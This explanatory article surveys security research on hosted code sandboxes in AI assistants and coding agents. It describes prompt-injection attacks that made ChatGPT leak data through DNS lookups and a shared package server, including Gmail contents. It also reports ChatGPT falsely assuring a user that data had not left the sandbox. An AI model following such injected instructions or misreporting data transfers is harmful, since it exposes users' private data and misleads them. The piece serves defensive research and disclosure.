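# The security record of hosted code-execution sandboxes in AI assistants and cloud coding agents

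## What a hosted sandbox is and which boundaries researchers test

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, write and run programs. The programs usually run on the provider's servers inside a hosted sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, which network addresses it can contact and what it can damage. OpenAI released ChatGPT's Code Interpreter in 2023, and security researchers have since examined hosted sandboxes at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin.

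Two kinds of product depend on hosted sandboxes: code interpreters and cloud coding agents. A chat assistant uses a code interpreter to write and run code, usually to analyse files. A cloud coding agent copies a code repository (a project's files and their change history) into a remote environment and works on it there. The code can access very different things in each.

### A spreadsheet in a chat assistant

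Suppose a shop owner uploads a year of sales figures to ChatGPT and asks which products sold best. The browser sends the file and the question to OpenAI's API server, which is outside the sandbox and manages the owner's account and conversation. The language model, also outside the sandbox, receives the question and replies with Python code but does not run it.

The code runs in the sandbox. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, Sean Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, describes how this worked in ChatGPT, based on tests from 2024. When a question called for code or came with a file, the service started a container for the conversation. A small web application in the container saved the file to a data folder and passed the model's Python to a Jupyter kernel, the process that runs the code and keeps its variables between steps. The result went back through the web application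 and the API server. Park could see the processes inside the container and deduced the layout of the servers outside it from them.

While the code runs, the sandbox holds the sales figures, any other files from the same session, the model's scripts and the provider's support software. The task needs no password, access token or internet connection. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* stated in August 2026 that the Python environment cannot make external web requests. In the developer version, according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* in late 2026, a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then discards its data.

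### A bug report in a cloud coding agent

To have Codex fix a bug, a developer first connects an account on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. According to OpenAI's 2026 *Codex Manual*, this connection lets Codex work with the code in the developer's repositories and create pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person can review and accept. The developer can then start a cloud task by tagging Codex on a bug report, as OpenAI describes in its product overview.

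OpenAI's machines create an environment, clone the repository into it and check out a branch. The project's setup script then installs the libraries that the code needs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* in 2026, this setup phase has network access and any secrets the developer configured, while the agent phase has neither by default. In the agent phase, the model reads the bug report and the relevant files and requests a command, and the sandbox runs it and returns the output. This loop repeats until the model has a fix. Finally, the pull request appears on GitHub under the authority that the developer granted at the start.

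The sandbox in this case holds a company's source code, and the system needs a credential to change that code. Products keep this credential in different places. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, in July 2026 Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex cloud, gave each session a fresh virtual machine and kept the real GitHub token outside it. The machine held only a restricted substitute, which a proxy checked and exchanged for the real token. The proxy accepted changes only to the session's current branch. Other secrets had no such protection, because any command could read the environment variables, the named settings that a session receives at startup. Anthropic told users to keep API keys out of them.

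### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, claim memory and use the network, and they request these services through system calls. A container is a set of processes with its own view of files and network. In ordinary containers, system calls go directly to the host machine's kernel, which all the containers share. Edera, which sells a stronger form of isolation, calls this shared kernel the weak point of containers. An attacker who exploits a single kernel bug can get from one container to the host and every other container on it. Park found that ChatGPT's sandbox used Docker, a common tool for running containers, under Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many hosts, called nodes.

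gVisor, a software layer from Google, places a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, implements system calls, memory management and the other kernel functions that a program needs. The program's system calls go to the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary application on the host and, as gVisor's introduction to its security explains, makes only limited calls of its own to the host's kernel. The purpose, in the words of gVisor's *Security Model*, is "additional defense against the exploitation of kernel bugs". An attacker therefore usually has to break the Sentry before attacking the host. gVisor has no say in which files the provider leaves inside the sandbox or what the provider's network rules allow, and a perfectly sound gVisor installation can still leak through either.

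A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts for one task or session and has its own kernel. A bug in that kernel gives an attacker control of only the microVM. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into virtual ones, or in the virtual disks and network cards it supplies. Product names don't reliably show which of these technologies is in use, so researchers generally have to inspect the sandbox from the inside. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation calls its container a "fully sandboxed virtual machine", although containers and virtual machines are different things.

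### Five boundaries

The findings about these products concern five boundaries, and a sandbox can hold at one of them while it fails at another.

The nearest boundary protects the files inside the sandbox. Some belong to the user and some to the provider, which has to install its own software to make the environment work. If this boundary fails, an attacker can read or alter the user's documents, or read code and configuration that the provider meant to keep private. Even unremarkable provider files can help an attacker plan a further attack.

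Network egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox. Providers block it, limit it to an allowlist of approved addresses, or leave it open, and the choice differs even within one company. ChatGPT's data analysis had no web access in August 2026, and Codex cloud's agent phase had none by default, but OpenAI's guide to its hosted agent sandboxes listed outbound access as the default in late 2026. Sending data out counts as a bypass only where the provider promised to prevent it. Simon Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, found that in January 2026 ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary requests from user code but let package managers fetch software through internal proxies, and that a separate privileged tool could download certain public files.

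If egress control fails, an attacker can carry data out of the sandbox, which is called exfiltration. One route is the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. To answer a query, a resolver passes it to the name server responsible for the domain, and an attacker who owns the domain can run that server and log every query. Code in the sandbox can therefore send out a piece of data by including it in the name it looks up. This technique, called DNS tunnelling, works wherever the sandbox can resolve outside names, even if every web connection fails.

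Credentials let code act as the user or machine they were issued to. A stolen GitHub token can give access to repositories unrelated to the current task, and it works even after the sandbox is gone, until it expires or its owner revokes it. Cloud machines can also get temporary keys from a metadata endpoint, a local network address where they read their own settings. The endpoint accepts any request from the machine as the machine's own, so sandboxed code that can reach it may receive whatever rights the provider or customer gave that machine, such as permission to read stored files.

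Users should not be able to see each other's sessions. A cloud provider's customers, called tenants, share hardware and often storage and management services, so one tenant's data can leak to another through a badly separated disk or a guessable session identifier even when the kernel works correctly. An attacker can then get strangers' files and conversations. Isolation can also fail on a smaller scale, between two people who use the same assistant.

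The host lies beneath all of these. Running code or writing files on the host is a sandbox escape, and it can expose every sandbox on the machine, the host's credentials, and its connections to the provider's internal network. An escape is in theory the most serious failure, but its effect depends on what else is on the host. An attacker gains little from a host that serves one customer and holds no keys.

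### Why running code is no flaw

In most software, letting a stranger run arbitrary code on the company's server is a critical vulnerability, but in a code interpreter it is the intended use. A screenshot of ChatGPT listing the files in its own sandbox shows only that the sandbox runs commands, and OpenAI's bug bounty excludes code execution inside the sandbox for this reason. A finding needs to cross one of the five boundaries.

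The same caution applies to gaining root, the administrator account on a Linux system. The value of this kind of privilege escalation inside a sandbox depends largely on what it lets an attacker do next. On a long-lived server, root lets an intruder read everyone's files and hide the intrusion. In a container that serves one conversation and then disappears, the ordinary account can already read the user's files and run programs, so root may add little. In ChatGPT's sandbox, however, Park found that code ran under a limited account and that only root could open the folder of the web application that talks to OpenAI's servers. Root would have given control of that application, which would have been useful to the extent that the servers trusted its replies. Root can also make more attacks on the kernel possible.

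A sandbox's short life is also a limited defence. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park describes a program that stayed active in the background of ChatGPT's sandbox and replaced the links in Word and Excel documents as they arrived, and shows a Word document before and after. The program needed neither root access nor an escape from the sandbox. The sandbox stopped such programs at the end of a session, but Park noted that a session could last several hours, and every document uploaded in that time was exposed.

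### Where hostile code comes from

The account holder is the simplest source of an attack. This person can ask for any code to be run and already owns the files in the session, so reading them gains nothing. The attack matters when it reaches the provider's secrets, another tenant or the host.

A third party has no access to the session and has to work through the model. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or document, in the hope that the model follows them. It works because models do not reliably separate the user's request from the attacker's instructions when both arrive as text. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report that asks the agent to reproduce an error by running a script. The script sends the latest commit message (a developer's note on a code change) to an outside server. The attack works only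 if the model complies and the sandbox has a network path out. This risk is one of OpenAI's reasons for turning internet access off by default.

In Park's threat model, attackers want the user's conversations, memory and uploaded documents, and the contents of the sandbox are rarely their main target. This is reasonable for a chat assistant, although uploaded documents are in the sandbox during the session. It does not apply to a coding agent, whose sandbox contains the source code.

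A person who controls a repository or a shared assistant may not need to persuade the model to do anything. Setup scripts and software libraries can run code during installation. According to Anthropic's documentation of July 2026, Claude Code on the web also loaded settings from the cloned repository, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. Whoever can change those files can influence the session of anyone who opens the repository. The builder of a custom version of ChatGPT is in a similar position because they supply its instructions and files, and other people then bring their own data to it. The difficulty of such an attack depends on how easily the attacker can get a change accepted or get strangers to use the assistant.

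### Reports, bounties and scores

A researcher who finds a flaw normally sends the provider a private vulnerability report that explains how to reproduce it and what harm it could do. The provider tries the steps, decides whether it agrees, and fixes the product or declines to. The researcher usually publishes the finding after the fix or after a deadline, often 90 days. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for such reports, under rules that define which products and kinds of flaw qualify. Payment shows that the provider accepted a problem as real, but not necessarily that it accepted everything the researcher inferred from it. A provider may reject a report only because the behaviour fell outside the rules.

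Some flaws also receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The number publicly identifies the flaw but does not indicate its severity. The catalogue developed around software that customers install and have to update themselves. A provider can repair a hosted sandbox without any action by customers, and many flaws repaired this way never receive a number, so a CVE count is a poor measure of how often these products fail.

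Severity is rated separately, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw (over a network or only locally, with or without an account, with or without a victim's help) with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also depends on whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. A flaw that lets any logged-in user read highly confidential data over the network, with no special conditions and no victim's help, scores 6.5 if the damage stays within that component and 7.7 if it spreads to another. Researchers and providers often disagree about whether damage from a sandbox flaw has spread in this sense, so they can score the same flaw differently even when they agree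 on every technical fact.

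## Readable files, shared sessions and a DNS leak in ChatGPT's code interpreter

In May 2023, a ChatGPT user with early access to Code Interpreter spent about 20 hours testing the limits of its sandbox. The user, who admitted to knowing little about cybersecurity, first asked GPT-4, the model behind the tool, which rules it had to follow. According to its reply, every conversation was isolated, it could not run system commands, its programs had time and storage limits, and it could read, write and delete files only in one data folder. The user then got it to break each of these rules and published the results on an online forum.

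This took more persistence than skill. GPT-4 sometimes refused to list files but listed them when the tester named a folder. OpenAI had removed the ping program, which checks whether another computer is reachable, but Python libraries could do the same job. The tester never reached the internet with them. Each Python process had a time limit, but the model could start several in a row within one reply. The tester also found a folder marked "internal", which held OpenAI's code for handling requests to the sandbox. Some of the rules may not have existed, since GPT-4 was the only source for them, and the tester later guessed that the model had made up at least a third.

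An OpenAI developer who had worked on the feature replied under the post that OpenAI did not intend either the Python interpreter or the model as a security boundary. The developer said the sandbox held nothing private, and OpenAI did not mind users reading the service code inside it, much as Amazon would not mind customers looking around a virtual machine they had rented. Many of the limits were there to guide the model or to stop users from accidentally breaking their own machine, while others, such as the lack of internet access, protected outsiders. The developer added that there were also controls outside the sandbox that users could not see.

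This is a sensible design. A persistent user can talk a language model out of most rules, so a provider that lets a model write code has to assume that the user will eventually run whatever they like. The network block therefore has to work, and the sandbox can't contain anyone else's data. Researchers later found problems with both.

The first of these already appeared in the 2023 post, whose tester had saved a file in one conversation and found it again in another. The developer confirmed that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox and conceded that the overlap was "a bit surprising", but said it had no security impact. The tester had never seen two users on the same machine. The developer was more or less right in May 2023, because the same person owned both conversations and had written the instructions in each.

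### One container for all of a user's GPTs

Later in 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a builder sets up with instructions, reference files (which OpenAI calls knowledge files) and links to outside services. Each user still had one sandbox, so a stranger's instructions could now direct code in the same container as the user's files from other chats.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early November 2023 and made it public a few months later in *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger put a file into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then opened a public custom GPT that had Code Interpreter switched on and asked it to list the files it could see. The list included that file. Both conversations also had the same hostname, a machine's name on its network, so they were running in one container. The custom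 GPT could both read and overwrite the file.

A user who analysed their bank records in ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT gave that GPT access to the records. The people who built GPTs were exposed too. As soon as a GPT used Code Interpreter, the service copied its knowledge files into the shared container, where any other GPT the user opened could read them. A malicious GPT could also overwrite a spreadsheet before a trustworthy one analysed it, and the user would have no reason to doubt the result.

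Each account had its own container, so files did not leak between users. An attacker could reach someone else's files only by getting that person to use a malicious GPT while the files were still there. This was possible because the GPTs a person used shared one container, where each could read files given to another. The service discarded idle containers after a while, which limited the exposure, but users could not tell when this would happen, and a command that had once seemed to force a reset no longer worked.

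Rehberger showed that one GPT could read and overwrite another's files, and concluded that a GPT's creator could steal them. Overwriting files didn't require sending them anywhere, but stealing them did, because a GPT's creator does not see other people's conversations with it. The malicious GPT could have used an Action, a connection through which a GPT passes data to an outside service, but ChatGPT normally asks the user to approve such a transfer.

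OpenAI confirmed that this was a security problem but did not answer Rehberger's follow-up questions. He published after more than 90 days, when OpenAI's only visible change had been to leave Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. He had recommended a separate container for every GPT session, and noted that Google's Bard (now Gemini) did not seem to share anything between chats. OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024, about six months after the report.

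### Directory listings, knowledge files and the bounty rule

That same month, Marco Figueroa, who manages bug bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, asked ChatGPT to tidy up some Python code and got a "directory not found" error, which suggested that ChatGPT was using a real file system. *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, 2024) reports that a plain request to list the files at the top of the system worked, as did a request to look inside OpenAI's internal folder. Figueroa then uploaded a small script, had ChatGPT run it, moved it from the data folder to another one and listed that folder to confirm the move.

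Figueroa also extracted the instructions of a custom GPT and downloaded its knowledge files by asking ChatGPT to pack them into a zip archive. The GPT belonged to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, so the test exposed no outsider's data. In another experiment, Figueroa shared a conversation and opened it from a second account, which could then access a file from the first.

The news site BleepingComputer saw the report before publication and counted five flaws, of which OpenAI showed interest in only one. It also reported that OpenAI still blocked internet access from the sandbox, restricted sensitive files and folders, and tried to restrict commands that might help someone break out. Figueroa did not get past the internet block or reach the host.

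Figueroa had hoped for a reward of up to $20,000, but OpenAI's bounty rules excluded the finding. Willison quotes the rule in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*. It describes running code inside the Python sandbox as "an intended product feature". A researcher who thinks their code ran outside the sandbox must include the system information in their report. If it shows a Linux kernel from 2016, and the only user is called "sandbox", the researcher is still inside. Willison found the rule more useful than OpenAI's official documentation of the tool.

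The old kernel date probably comes from gVisor, Google's substitute kernel, though it alarmed some readers, who took it to mean that OpenAI had not updated its machines in years. When a program requests the kernel version, gVisor returns its own value instead of the host's, and for years that value was 4.4.0 with a build date in January 2016. The version is therefore also a reasonable first test for an escape, because code that had reached the host would normally see a newer kernel.

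Figueroa rejected OpenAI's interpretation in Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, calling the behaviour "a pure design flaw" and predicting that the visible details would one day help someone find an unknown bug and escape the sandbox. OpenAI replied that none of the behaviour was a vulnerability or unexpected, and that the research contained "technical inaccuracies", which it did not specify in that reply. In a public discussion of Figueroa's post, Willison also saw little that looked like a vulnerability, except for the knowledge files.

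OpenAI and Willison have the better case on the directories and file movements. Users were moving their own files around a machine OpenAI provided, and OpenAI's developer had said in 2023 that anyone could look at the rest. Figueroa's warning has some merit because knowing the layout helps an attacker plan an escape, but a sandbox that relied on keeping its folder names secret would not have stayed safe for long.

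The sandbox has little bearing on whether a custom GPT's instructions stay confidential. The model receives them as text in every conversation and can repeat them without opening a file, so no container can protect confidential information that a builder puts in them.

Code Interpreter exposed builders' knowledge files by letting strangers download them. According to Dark Reading, OpenAI's guide warned builders to leave out anything they did not want users to know, and the upload screen included the notice "Files can be downloaded when Code Interpreter is enabled." Figueroa replied that organisations had uploaded sensitive material anyway, thinking that nobody else could get at it. Willison suggested letting builders choose, for each file, whether the GPT could only search it for passages or could also open it in Code Interpreter. The on-screen warning protected only builders who read it,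 but it meant that OpenAI had not promised to keep the files secret.

The shared conversation is harder to judge because it gives the recipient more than the user intended only if the user doesn't realize that the chat's files are shared along with the text. Figueroa showed that files could be transferred between two accounts this way, but did not show a recipient reaching files from outside the shared chat, which would have been much worse.

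### Package installs and downloads in January 2026

At first the sandbox could not fetch anything itself. Willison explained in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* that during the 2023 test phase, a user who wanted an extra Python library had to download the package on their own computer and upload it to the chat. ChatGPT could then install it for the rest of that conversation.

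By January 2026 OpenAI had changed this without announcing it. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that ChatGPT could run shell commands directly and no longer had to start them from Python. It could also run programs in ten more languages, including JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. The new features also worked in a free account. Willison could find no documentation for them, so he learned how they worked by asking ChatGPT to examine its own container.

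Settings in the container directed pip and npm, the standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages, to OpenAI's internal package server. The server ran Artifactory, JFrog's commercial software for storing and distributing packages. The settings included a username, "reader", and a password for the server, as well as the network label "caas_packages_only". They also listed package sources for Rust and Docker, neither of which the container had.

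The separate download tool, container.download, could have bypassed the network block. A prompt injection could have told the model to "download" an address on the attacker's server with the user's private data added to the end. The server would have logged the address, including the data, whatever file it returned. Willison tried to build such an address, but the tool rejected it because nobody had viewed it earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT's browsing tool accepted an address with a short piece of added text but blocked one with a longer addition that contained earlier messages. Willison concluded that the download feature was probably safe, but wondered whether it would withstand an attack by a determined professional.

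Willison's tests covered the tools OpenAI had built to fetch data. Meanwhile, a professional team was examining DNS, a more basic service that almost every networked computer uses.

### Data in DNS lookups

OpenAI blocked code in ChatGPT's container from connecting to outside servers, but the code could still make DNS lookups, which request a server's address. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers used these lookups to carry data out of the container and commands back in.

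The leak used DNS tunnelling. A program in the sandbox encodes each piece of data as letters and digits and looks it up as part of a name under the attacker's domain. Because each name is new, the provider's resolver has no cached answer and forwards the query to the attacker's name server. The sandbox never connects to that server directly, so the only traffic visible to a firewall that checks just the sandbox's own connections is a query to the resolver.

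Each DNS lookup can carry only a little data. A domain name can have about 250 characters, and some of these are needed for the attacker's domain, the dots between the name's parts and a number that puts the pieces of data in order. Suppose 200 are left. DNS treats capital and small letters as the same, so a common encoding uses only 32 symbols (the 26 letters and six digits). Each symbol therefore carries 5 bits (32 = 2^5), and 200 symbols carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

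200 characters × 5 bits = 1,000 bits = 125 bytes per lookup

100,000 bytes ÷ 125 bytes = 800 lookups

At ten lookups a second, a 100,000-byte file would take 80 seconds to send. A large scan or a video would need far more lookups and might well attract attention. But a language model is very good at writing summaries, and a 500-byte summary needs only four lookups. Such a slow channel is therefore more dangerous in an assistant than in most other software, because an attacker does not need a whole 40-page contract if the model can pick out the price and the termination date.

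Check Point Research showed the attack in two settings. In the first, the victim pastes a malicious prompt into an ordinary conversation. ChatGPT keeps answering as usual while sending summaries of the victim's later messages to the attacker's server without any warning. The attacker can write the prompt to collect the victim's own words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions.

The attack therefore depends on people pasting text from strangers, as many do. Lists of "best prompts" are common on websites and social media, and most users don't expect a prompt to send their data anywhere. Check Point also suggested disguising the malicious prompt as a way to unlock paid features for free. A user trying to trick ChatGPT expects the text to look odd, so they are less likely to question an unreadable block in the middle.

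The second demonstration used a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The victim did not have to paste anything, because the builder had put the malicious instructions into the GPT itself. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The GPT gave one, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not and that the file was in a secure internal location.

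A builder could have sent data out of ChatGPT legitimately through an Action, which shows the user a dialog with the destination and the data and lets them refuse. The DNS route produced no dialog. According to Check Point, the model assumed that the container could not send anything out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. That would explain both the missing warning and the false answer, but it is an interpretation of the model's behaviour that the demonstrations did not test separately.

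The channel also carried data into the container. The attacker's name server can put a few bytes into each answer, and a program in the container can assemble these into a command. Check Point used this to run a remote shell, which lets someone type commands on a distant machine and read the results. Neither the commands nor the results appeared in the chat, and the commands did not pass through the model, so its safety training and checks had no effect on them.

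OpenAI lets users run commands in the sandbox, but this shell let an attacker do so too. The attacker could read whatever the victim uploaded to that session, without having to predict what would be worth taking when writing the original prompt. The shell ran inside the victim's container, and Check Point did not report using it to reach the host or another user's container. It was therefore a failure of egress control rather than a sandbox escape, and gVisor or a microVM would not have prevented it. Amazon's code interpreter also had a DNS path.

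OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its account on 30 March. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem internally. That may well be true, but it is not publicly known when OpenAI found the problem or when the leak first became possible. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, an account by an independent tester that was online by December 2024, reports that DNS did not work in the container at all. If that test was sound, the leak appeared during the following 14 months, perhaps as OpenAI added features that relied on the network. It was probably still open when Willison tested the download tool in January.

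Check Point reported no case in which a real attacker had used the channel. This is only limited evidence that none did, because a victim would have noticed nothing and the best record of an attack would be in the logs of the resolvers that handled the lookups, which outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers showed that the attack worked in their own sessions, and no victims are publicly known.

Companies that use ChatGPT could have done little about the leak. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News (2026) that nobody should assume AI tools are secure by default, and the article recommends that organisations add their own layer of security. *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw* (Underhill, 2026) suggests monitoring DNS, among other measures, but a company watching its own DNS traffic would have missed the lookups, because they started on OpenAI's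 servers and never crossed the customer's network. Underhill's other advice, to put less sensitive data into the tool and to review custom GPTs before staff use them, would have helped more.

OpenAI's statements about the sandbox could have been literally true even while medical data was leaving through DNS. Check Point quotes OpenAI as describing a runtime that could not make "direct outbound network requests", and OpenAI's help page of August 2026 ruled out external web requests. A DNS lookup is not a web request, and because the resolver forwards it, it is arguably not direct either. Most readers, though, would have understood both statements to mean that data stays in the sandbox.

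### A message channel between accounts

In September 2026 Check Point also reported that containers from unrelated ChatGPT accounts could exchange data through the package server, an Artifactory service. OpenAI had isolated the containers from each other and from the internet, but all of them could reach this server.

Artifactory lets users attach properties, which are short text or binary notes, to stored items. The researchers wrote a property from one account's container and read it from another account's container moments later, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. They split longer data across several properties and reassembled it after reading. Willison's January listing shows an account named "reader" for this service, but the account the researchers used, whether or not it was the same one, could also write.

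The attack needed no outside server. The attacker used their own ChatGPT session to leave a command on the package server, and had to plant an instruction in the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant it: a prompt that the victim pastes, a shared conversation that already contains the instruction, or a custom GPT configured with it. When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the hidden command, carried it out and left the result on the package server for the attacker to collect.

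In the demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT, and the hidden command told ChatGPT to retrieve email data from it. ChatGPT fetched the emails from outside the sandbox, using the permission the victim had granted, and then used the container to pass them on. Check Point called an assistant in this position a "coerced insider". How much an attacker could take depended on what the victim had connected, which could range from nothing to a company's files in Google Drive and its code on GitHub.

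Unlike Rehberger's finding, this one breached the separation between users, but only in a limited way. The attacker could not open a stranger's container and browse its files, because something in the victim's session had to read the command and write the answer. The shared server provided a channel between the sessions, but the attacker needed prompt injection to make the victim's session use it. TechRadar's headline about strangers reading Gmail messages is accurate only if the stranger has first got a malicious instruction into the victim's chat.

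The channel had closed by the time Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the Artifactory instance involved. Willison (2026) published *Understanding ChatGPT Work* on 30 August 2026. The AI Wire's summary of it, *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), says that the container in ordinary ChatGPT could no longer install packages. OpenAI may have removed the feature because of Check Point's report. The timing fits, but Willison described the change only as an apparent regression, and nobody has publicly connected the two.

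eSecurity Planet recommends that users disconnect services the assistant does not need and choose the "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT request approval before a connected app acts. In the Gmail attack, this setting would have shown the user an approval request, but the user would still have had to read and refuse it.

### Open internet access in ChatGPT Work

By the end of August 2026, the container in ordinary ChatGPT chats was nearly as closed as it had been in 2023. OpenAI had put open network access into a different product, ChatGPT Work, which it announced on 9 July 2026 for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. ChatGPT Work carries out longer tasks in a cloud environment with its own browser. Code running there can copy repositories from GitHub, install packages and contact outside services. The AI Wire reports that Willison found the default policy appeared to allow every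 domain, whereas Claude's code interpreter allowed only a short list.

An attacker doesn't need DNS tunnelling in such an environment, because an ordinary web request can send data out. Willison also found that all of a user's Work sessions shared one persistent file system, and that a file saved in one session was immediately visible in another running at the same time. This is close to the arrangement that the OpenAI developer had called harmless in 2023. It is riskier in Work because a session that reads a malicious web page may be able to reach files from every other task and has a way to send them out. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that attack on Work. Willison complained that OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against prompt injection, and could only guess that it used the same automatic review of actions as Codex.

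## Internal Google files inside Gemini's Python sandbox

In August 2024, security researchers Roni Carta and Justin Gardner examined the Python sandbox in Google's assistant Gemini. They found no connection like the ones OpenAI had overlooked in ChatGPT's container, where data left first through DNS and then through a shared package server. They still extracted a 579 MB program file containing internal Google material by having the sandbox print it as text.

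They did this at bugSWAT, a live event where Google invites outside researchers to attack its products. Sixteen researchers attended in Las Vegas that month (Google, 2025). *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) recounts the 2023 event, where Carta and Gardner worked with a third researcher, Joseph Thacker. Carta credits the 2024 find to the two of them, without Thacker.

### A large file in a small sandbox

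Google gave the participants a preview of the next Gemini update. In this version, users could click a button to run Gemini's Python code in the sandbox. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) explains that users could replace that code with their own before running it. The pair therefore didn't have to persuade the model to write the code they wanted to run.

The sandbox used gVisor, and Google offered up to $100,000 for an escape, but Carta knew of nobody who had managed one. A member of Google's security team suggested an easier goal: getting a command line inside the sandbox and looking for data that should not be there. The sandbox had no command line and could run only a specially compiled version of Python, but Python can list folders and read files. A listing soon turned up the 579 MB file, the program that ran users' code.

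The file's name had been visible for months. Johann Rehberger, who reported the shared containers in ChatGPT, had explored the same sandbox when the assistant was still called Bard. Printing was unreliable then, so he had Bard draw file names on a chart. Embrace The Red's *Exploring Google Bard's Data Visualization Feature (Code Interpreter)* lists a file with the same name in the same folder. Rehberger found no data from earlier sessions and nothing he considered sensitive, and he did not report unpacking the file.

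### Copying the file through printed output

Carta and Gardner first tried to print the whole file in the output that Gemini shows after running a program. The file was a binary, so they had to convert it to text before printing it. They used base64, a common encoding that turns every three bytes into four characters and so makes the data a third larger.

579 MB × 4/3 = 772 MB of text

That made the sandbox freeze until it timed out. The pair then tried to send the data out over the network, but ordinary connections, web requests and DNS lookups all failed. They went back to printing, this time in pieces of about 10 MB, which took roughly 58 runs. A tool on their own computer repeated the request to Gemini with a new starting point each time and collected the output, and they then joined the pieces.

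No provider can completely prevent users from copying files out through a code interpreter's output, because an interpreter that returns no output is useless. Limiting the output only slows the copying. If Google had allowed 100,000 characters per run, copying the file would have taken about 7,720 runs, which is tedious but easy to automate.

The printed text went only to the person who had asked for it, so this method would not have helped a stranger steal a user's spreadsheet. A network block protects users from outsiders, but here the user was the attacker and the files belonged to Google, so the block did not protect the files.

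### Cleared source code and uncleared definitions

The text inside the program referred repeatedly to google3, Google's internal code repository. A tool that unpacks embedded files then produced folders of Python source code. One folder belonged to the assistant and held 22 files, which covered running Python, drawing charts and passing requests to services such as Google Flights. One file contained a random-looking string meant to detect attempts to dump the script.

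Google's security team had approved the Python code for public exposure well before launch, so the leak was less serious than it looked. The anti-dumping string was a leftover. Most of the source code that Carta's title refers to is therefore code that Google had accepted users might read, much as OpenAI accepted that users could read the service code in ChatGPT's container.

Google had not meant to expose the proto files, which define the fields in messages that its programs exchange in a format called protocol buffers. The definition of a login request, for example, might list fields for an account, a token and a reason for access, but not anyone's actual account or token. Carta and Gardner found these definitions by searching the readable text in the program.

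One of the files set out the categories Google uses to classify user data. Carta withheld its extracted text for legal reasons. Other files came from Google's security systems. Carta lists 16 of these by name, on subjects such as credentials, permissions and types of identity. Carta reports checking that the contents of one file on authentication were present.

The classification file was the closest the pair came to user data, and it held only the categories. They did not obtain other users' files or conversations, passwords, working access tokens, or Gemini's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The code they found only runs programs for the model. In a public discussion of the post, a Google engineer who worked on the sandbox called the title "a bit sensationalized", but stressed that all the comments were personal opinion.

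It's hard to say how much harm the definitions could have done. Carta calls them highly confidential, but others in the same discussion replied that these definitions and many more had been on GitHub for about seven years, after an earlier flaw exposed them. An attacker who has a definition knows how to structure the data but still needs a system that will accept it. Still, a definition can save a lot of guesswork, and small leaks sometimes lead to greater access. brutecat's *StubZero* describes how an information leak from debugging pages in a different Google system led to running code on Google Cloud's production machines, a flaw later catalogued as CVE-2026-2031.

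### How the definitions got into the sandbox

An automated step in Google's build process added security definitions to any program that seemed to need them to enforce internal rules. It added them to the sandbox program, which did not need them. Carta reports that the security team had thoroughly reviewed the sandbox's contents before release. It is not publicly known whether the reviewers looked at the finished program or only at the code that went into it. A text search of the finished file would have found the definitions, since that is how Carta and Gardner found them.

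gVisor could not have helped. When Python asks to read a file that belongs to the sandbox, gVisor's job is to supply it. The host stayed out of reach throughout, and so did the internet and other people's sessions. The sandbox held at those boundaries and still gave away what Google had packed into it.

Because of how Gemini's sandboxes start, any packing mistake also reaches every session. The Google engineer explained that the system used gVisor's checkpoint and restore feature to start sandboxes quickly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running sandbox. Chen, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) write in *Blink and it's back* that it includes every process, open file and network socket, and the application's memory. They restored a 2 GiB sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk, and in 71 milliseconds when the data was already in memory.

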